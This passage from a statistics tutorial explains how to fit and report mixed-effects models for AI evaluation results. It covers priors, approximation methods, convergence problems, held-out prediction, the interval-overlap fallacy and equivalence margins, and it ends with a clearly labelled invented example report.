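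Priors for the spread of random effects need the most care, especially with few clusters. The GAIA analysis by Luettgau and colleagues uses a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.5 for the standard deviation between tasks. If that standard deviation were 0.5 and the typical pass rate were 50%, 95% of tasks would have pass rates between 27% and 73%, but the observed rates clustered at 0% and 100%.

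With 165 tasks, the data can outweigh this prior. If we knew each task's effect exactly and the effects had a standard deviation of 2.7, the most probable standard deviation under the model would be 2.5 with 165 tasks and 1.6 with five. If doubling the width of the prior changes the conclusion, only data from more clusters can resolve the question.

### Likelihood approximations and Bayesian sampling

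To fit a mixed-effects model, the software has to work out how probable each task's results are, averaged over all possible values of the task's random effect. This average is an integral, and for passes, grades and most counts it has no exact formula. There are three common ways around this:

- The Laplace approximation replaces the curve under the integral with a normal curve that has the same peak. It is fast.
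- Adaptive quadrature evaluates the curve at several points. It is more accurate, but ten points for one random effect become 100 for two and 1,000 for three.
- Bayesian sampling draws thousands of sets of parameter values, including the random effects, in proportion to their probability given the data and the priors. It is slow, but it also gives an interval for any quantity calculated from the parameters.

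Li and Signorelli (2026), in *A Comparison of R Packages for Estimating Generalized Linear Mixed Models*, tested seven packages on simulated pass/fail outcomes and Poisson counts. Each dataset had 50 to 200 people, with a maximum of either three or nine observations each, and the true standard deviation between people was 0.8. The average bias in the estimated standard deviation was 0.09 for lme4 with the Laplace approximation and 0.04 with quadrature. It was 0.17 for glmmTMB, which also uses Laplace, and 0.08 for the Bayesian packages brms and rstanarm. Fixed-effect estimates had smaller biases, averaging at most 0.07.

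Some of these differences come from the study's setup. Li and Signorelli could run lme4's quadrature only on the simpler models, and they limited brms to those models because it was so slow. They also used an additional check to screen out implausible lme4 fits but relied on glmmTMB's own check, which may explain part of the gap between these two packages, since both use the same approximation. brms compiles a new program for each model, while rstanarm's programs are already compiled, and on such small datasets compiling may take up most of brms's running time.

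Li and Signorelli recommend GLMMadaptive, which uses quadrature, and rstanarm for Bayesian work, but their data had only one kind of cluster. When random effects are crossed, as with prompts and a large pool of raters, the likelihood integral no longer splits into a small integral for each cluster, and quadrature soon becomes impractical. lme4 handles crossed random effects with the Laplace approximation.

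| Result | Model | Faster approximation | Bayesian sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Logistic | lme4, glmmTMB | brms, rstanarm |
| Passes out of n | Beta-binomial | glmmTMB | brms, HiBayES |
| Grades | Cumulative | ordinal | brms, HiBayES |
| Incidents | Negative binomial | glmmTMB, lme4 | brms, rstanarm |
| Incidents with a separate process for zeros | Zero-inflated or hurdle | glmmTMB | brms |

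HiBayES is a Python package, and the others run in R. For grades, brms also allows the spread to differ between systems, and can fit several outcomes jointly with correlated system effects. Li and Signorelli did not test negative binomial or ordinal models, so their results are only a rough guide to those models. It is sensible to build the model with a fast approximation and use Bayesian sampling for the final fit, especially when there are few clusters or one system never fails.

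### Singular fits, divergences and separation

| Problem | Sign | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Singular fit | A variance near 0, or a correlation near 1 or −1 | Drop terms the design cannot support, or use a prior that favours values away from 0 |
| Divergences | Warnings from the sampler | Rewrite the random effects, and tighten unrealistic priors |
| Separation | An enormous coefficient with an enormous standard error | Add a weak prior centred on zero |
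| Sensitivity to priors | Another reasonable prior changes the conclusion | Report both results |

A singular fit can occur even when clusters differ. If the true spread in severity among three raters is as large as the error in measuring each one, the usual estimate of that spread will be exactly zero about 39% of the time. With 20 raters, this will happen about 4% of the time. Mandujano Reyes fitted a mixed-effects model to simulated data that contained clusters, and it estimated every random-effect variance as zero. The model therefore reduced to an ordinary regression and showed no sign of clustering. Mandujano Reyes also calculated clustered standard errors directly, and they were 1.4 to 2.1 times the ordinary ones.

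lme4's *Test Fitted Model for (Near) Singularity* lists several remedies and notes that statisticians have not agreed on one. Simplifying the model is common. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025), a study of how LLMs judge conditional statements, dropped random slopes, which let an effect vary between clusters, after they produced singular fits. The simpler model assumes that the effect is the same in every scenario. If it is not, the standard error is too small, so it is worth checking the result against a Bayesian fit that keeps the slopes.

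Divergences occur in Bayesian sampling when the sampler takes steps too large for part of the space it is exploring. If the standard deviation ω between tasks is close to zero, every task effect must be too, which leaves a very narrow region. A sampler that keeps overshooting it will miss small values of ω and give biased estimates. The usual remedy is the non-centred form, which Luettgau and colleagues use:

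u_j = ω z_j, with z_j drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1

The sampler now draws z_j, whose spread does not depend on ω. Stan's documentation recommends trying such changes before reducing the sampler's step size.

Analysts also run several chains, which are separate runs of the sampler from different starting points. R-hat compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, and should be close to 1. Stan's guidance is to run at least four chains and to trust the final results only if R-hat is below 1.01 and the draws are equivalent to at least 400 independent ones. Li and Signorelli accepted R-hat values up to 1.1, which under that guidance is adequate only for early work, so the high convergence rates they found for the Bayesian packages may be overstated.

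Good diagnostics do not guarantee that the data can separate two terms. In *Illustration of simple problematic posteriors*, Vehtari (2021) fitted a model with two redundant intercepts. Each had a standard deviation of about 7, their correlation was −0.999, and the software gave no warning. The data determined only their sum well. Plotting pairs of parameters against each other reveals this problem, so it is a useful check when two terms in a count model might describe the same variation.

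Separation occurs when a predictor divides passes from failures perfectly, for example if system A passes every database task and B fails every one. The best-fitting coefficient is then infinite. Vehtari demonstrated this with ten results and no prior. The estimates reached 10⁴⁵, R-hat was 3.3, and more than 40% of the draws diverged. A normal prior with a standard deviation of 10 removed all the warnings and gave a slope of 15, with a 90% interval from 5.8 to 25. Vehtari also fitted the same data with a prior standard deviation of 1, which gave a slope of 1.2, with an interval from −0.02 to 2.5. The estimated size of the effect therefore came almost entirely from the prior. In such cases, an evaluator should report the raw results and say that the data do not put an upper limit on the difference.

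### Comparing simulated results with real ones

A model can converge and still describe the data badly. Simulated datasets, used earlier to check count models, can also reveal this for passes and grades, if the analyst compares the right feature of the real and simulated data. For the coding tasks, a good feature is the number of tasks that A always passes and B always fails. If the real data contain eight such tasks and the simulated datasets seldom contain more than two, the model needs a random effect for each pairing of system and task. The average pass rate is a poor feature to compare, because almost any fitted model will reproduce it.

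For grades, the analyst can compare how often each rater uses each grade in the real and simulated data. Drawing new task effects for each simulated dataset tests the assumed distribution of difficulty, while keeping the estimated task effects tests only the variation between attempts at the same task.

### New attempts, new prompts or new raters

When several models pass these checks, the analyst can compare how well they predict results they were not fitted to. Which results to hold out depends on the claim. For a claim about further attempts at the same tasks, it is enough to hold out some attempts at each task. For a claim about new tasks, the analyst has to hold out whole tasks, with all the attempts by both systems, and whole families if some tasks are variants of others. For a claim about new raters, the analyst has to hold out all of a rater's grades, so three raters provide only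 three tests.

A calculation for system A shows why the first kind of test cannot replace the second. A passes 60% of its attempts, so the variance of an attempt scored 1 or 0 is 0.24, split equally between and within tasks. Suppose task length explains half of the variance between tasks. The table gives the average squared error in predicting one attempt after ten attempts at each known task, ignoring the error in estimating the overall average.

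| Model | Next attempt at a known task | First attempt at a new task |
|---|---|---|
| Overall pass rate only | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| Task effects | 0.131 | 0.240 |
| Task effects and task length | 0.130 | 0.180 |

Task effects nearly halve the error on known tasks because they capture which tasks are hard for A, but they don't help with new tasks. Task length reduces the error on new tasks by a quarter. It makes almost no difference on known tasks, because the ten attempts at each task already show how hard it is. An analyst who tested the model only on further attempts at known tasks would conclude that task length didn't matter.

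This limits the model comparison in HiBayES. Luettgau and colleagues want to predict how systems will do in real use, and they compare models using WAIC, which they describe as equivalent to cross-validation. WAIC approximates one form of cross-validation, holding out one row of data at a time and predicting it from the rest. Each row is one system's total on one task at one effort setting, so other results for the same task stay in the data. The comparison therefore supports the beta-binomial model for predicting more results on the same 165 tasks, but it does not show which model would best predict results on new tasks.

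To test prediction on new tasks, an analyst could divide the 60 coding tasks into five groups of 12, fit the model to 48 tasks, predict the other 12, and repeat for each group. The predictions should average over the fitted distribution of task effects. The analyst should predict each task's total number of passes, because predicting attempts one by one cannot test the clustering of passes within tasks. For example, A has a 60% chance of passing any single attempt at a new task under both a binomial and a beta-binomial model, but its chance of passing all ten attempts is 0.6% under the binomial model and 26% under the beta-binomial.

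### From log-odds and log rates to useful units

Readers need results in percentage points, shares of grades and incidents per 100 runs. Converting a coefficient directly gives the conditional estimate, which is for a typical prompt. If that prompt's log-odds of a pass are 1, its pass rate is 73%. If the log-odds vary across prompts with a standard deviation ω of 2, the marginal estimate, averaged over prompts, is about 65%. A common shortcut approximates the marginal estimate by dividing the log-odds by √(1 + 0.35ω²) before converting, which gives 66%.

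The gap can be much larger for counts. With a standard deviation of 1.5 between scenarios on the log-rate scale, the average rate is e^(1.5²/2), or about 3.1 times the typical rate, and 77% of scenarios have a rate below the average. The factor is 2.1 at a standard deviation of 1.2 and 5.1 at 1.8, so uncertainty about the standard deviation makes the average rate uncertain even when the typical rate is well known.

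Bayesian sampling makes the conversion simple. For each draw of the parameters, the analyst simulates many new prompts, computes each system's pass rate on each prompt, averages the rates for each system and subtracts one average from the other. The middle 95% of these differences is the 95% interval for the difference on new prompts. For accuracy on the existing prompts, the analyst uses the estimated effects of those prompts instead of simulating new prompts. The same steps work for grades, with a quantity such as the share of answers that earn a 4 or higher.

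### Why overlapping intervals can mislead

Luettgau and colleagues compare systems by their separate 95% intervals. They conclude that two systems differ if the intervals do not overlap, which is sound. They also call the result inconclusive if the intervals partly overlap, and the systems equivalent if the narrower interval lies inside the wider one, but neither of these rules is sound.

Suppose two systems have pass rates of 50% and 56%, with independent standard errors of 2 points. Their 95% intervals, 46.1% to 53.9% and 52.1% to 59.9%, overlap, so the result is inconclusive under the rule. But the standard error of the difference is √(2² + 2²) = 2.8 points, which is less than the sum of the two standard errors because the two errors are unlikely to be large and in opposite directions at once. The 95% interval for the difference is therefore 0.5 to 11.5 points, which excludes zero. The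 gap would have to reach 7.8 points for the two intervals to separate, and equally good systems would differ by that much only about 0.6% of the time.

Shared prompts make the rule even less sensitive. In the invented evaluation, each system's standard error for new tasks is 4.7 points, so the intervals overlap widely, at about 51% to 69% for A and 43% to 61% for B. But the standard error of the difference, calculated earlier, is only 3.5 points, so the interval for A's 8-point lead is about 1 to 15 points. An analyst should always calculate the interval for the difference.

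When many systems are compared, some differences will look real by chance. Luettgau and colleagues argue that fitting a single model to all the systems removes the need to correct for multiple comparisons. That holds only to the extent that partial pooling draws the systems' estimates together, which happens very little with separate fixed effects and weak priors. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good systems, and uncorrected tests of the six pairs found at least one false difference in 19% of trials. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, reduced this to 4%. In the comparison of six real LLMs, 5 of 15 differences were significant before correction and 3 afterwards.

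### Equivalence needs a stated margin

The rule for equivalence is the more dangerous one. Suppose one system scores 50% with a standard error of 1 point, and another scores 56% with a standard error of 5 points. The first interval, 48% to 52%, lies inside the second, 46% to 66%, so the systems count as equivalent under the rule. But the interval for the difference runs from −4 to 16 points, so the second system could be far better. Poor testing also makes a finding of equivalence more likely, because having fewer results for one system widens its interval, which then more easily contains the other.

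To show equivalence, an evaluator first states the largest difference that would not matter, then checks whether the whole interval for the difference lies within that margin. Dubois and colleagues describe this method and mention a common default margin of −0.18 to 0.18 on the log-odds scale. A difference of 0.18 raises a pass rate of 50% by 4.5 percentage points but one of 95% by only 0.8, so a margin in percentage points is easier to justify. Because of how the variables are coded in one of their models, the coefficient is half the difference between two graders, so the analyst has to double it before comparing it with the margin.

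Showing equivalence takes a lot of data. With a standard error of 3.5 points, the coding test could not establish equivalence within 5 points even if A and B had the same observed pass rate. For a margin of 3 points, it would need about 300 tasks instead of 60, and more if the observed difference were not zero.

### What to report

NIST asks evaluators to state the statistical model they use and disclose its assumptions. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages affect AI judges' verdicts, is a good, brief example. It reports intraclass correlations of 0.066 for items and 0.026 for LLMs, states that the model converged, and gives the results of a simpler regression with errors clustered by item. The direction and significance of the effects were the same in both analyses.

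A report on an evaluation should include:

- the version and settings of each system, and the number of prompts, attempts, raters and runs
- whether the conclusions apply to these prompts and raters or to similar new ones
- the model formula, priors and software version
- the estimated spread of each random effect, with an interval
- the results of the convergence checks, and any term the analyst dropped and why
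- what the analyst held out when comparing models
- each difference in practical units, with its interval and a note on whether it is conditional or marginal
- any equivalence margin, when the evaluators chose it, and how many comparisons they made

For the invented evaluation, the results might read as follows. The convergence and sensitivity results are invented too.

> Systems A (version 1.2) and B (version 2.0) attempted the same 60 coding tasks ten times each. A passed 60% of attempts and B 52%. A's lead of 8 percentage points has a 95% interval of 4 to 12 points for these tasks and 1 to 15 points for similar new tasks. The same three raters graded both systems' answers to 40 prompts, and 60% of A's answers and 66% of B's earned a 4 or higher. The difference of −6 points (−18 to 6) applies to these raters and similar new prompts. The interval is too wide to show that either system writes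 better, or that the two are equivalent within the 5-point margin we chose before testing. In 2,000 runs each across 20 shared scenarios, A caused 2.0 incidents per 100 runs and B 3.0. For similar new scenarios, B's rate is 1.5 times A's (0.8 to 2.9), so the evidence that B is riskier is weak. We fitted separate logistic, cumulative and negative binomial models in brms and averaged the estimates over prompts or scenarios. All models had random effects for prompts or scenarios and for their pairings with systems, and the graded model had a fixed effect for each rater. R-hat was below 1.01 throughout, there were no divergences, and doubling the width of the priors changed none of these conclusions.
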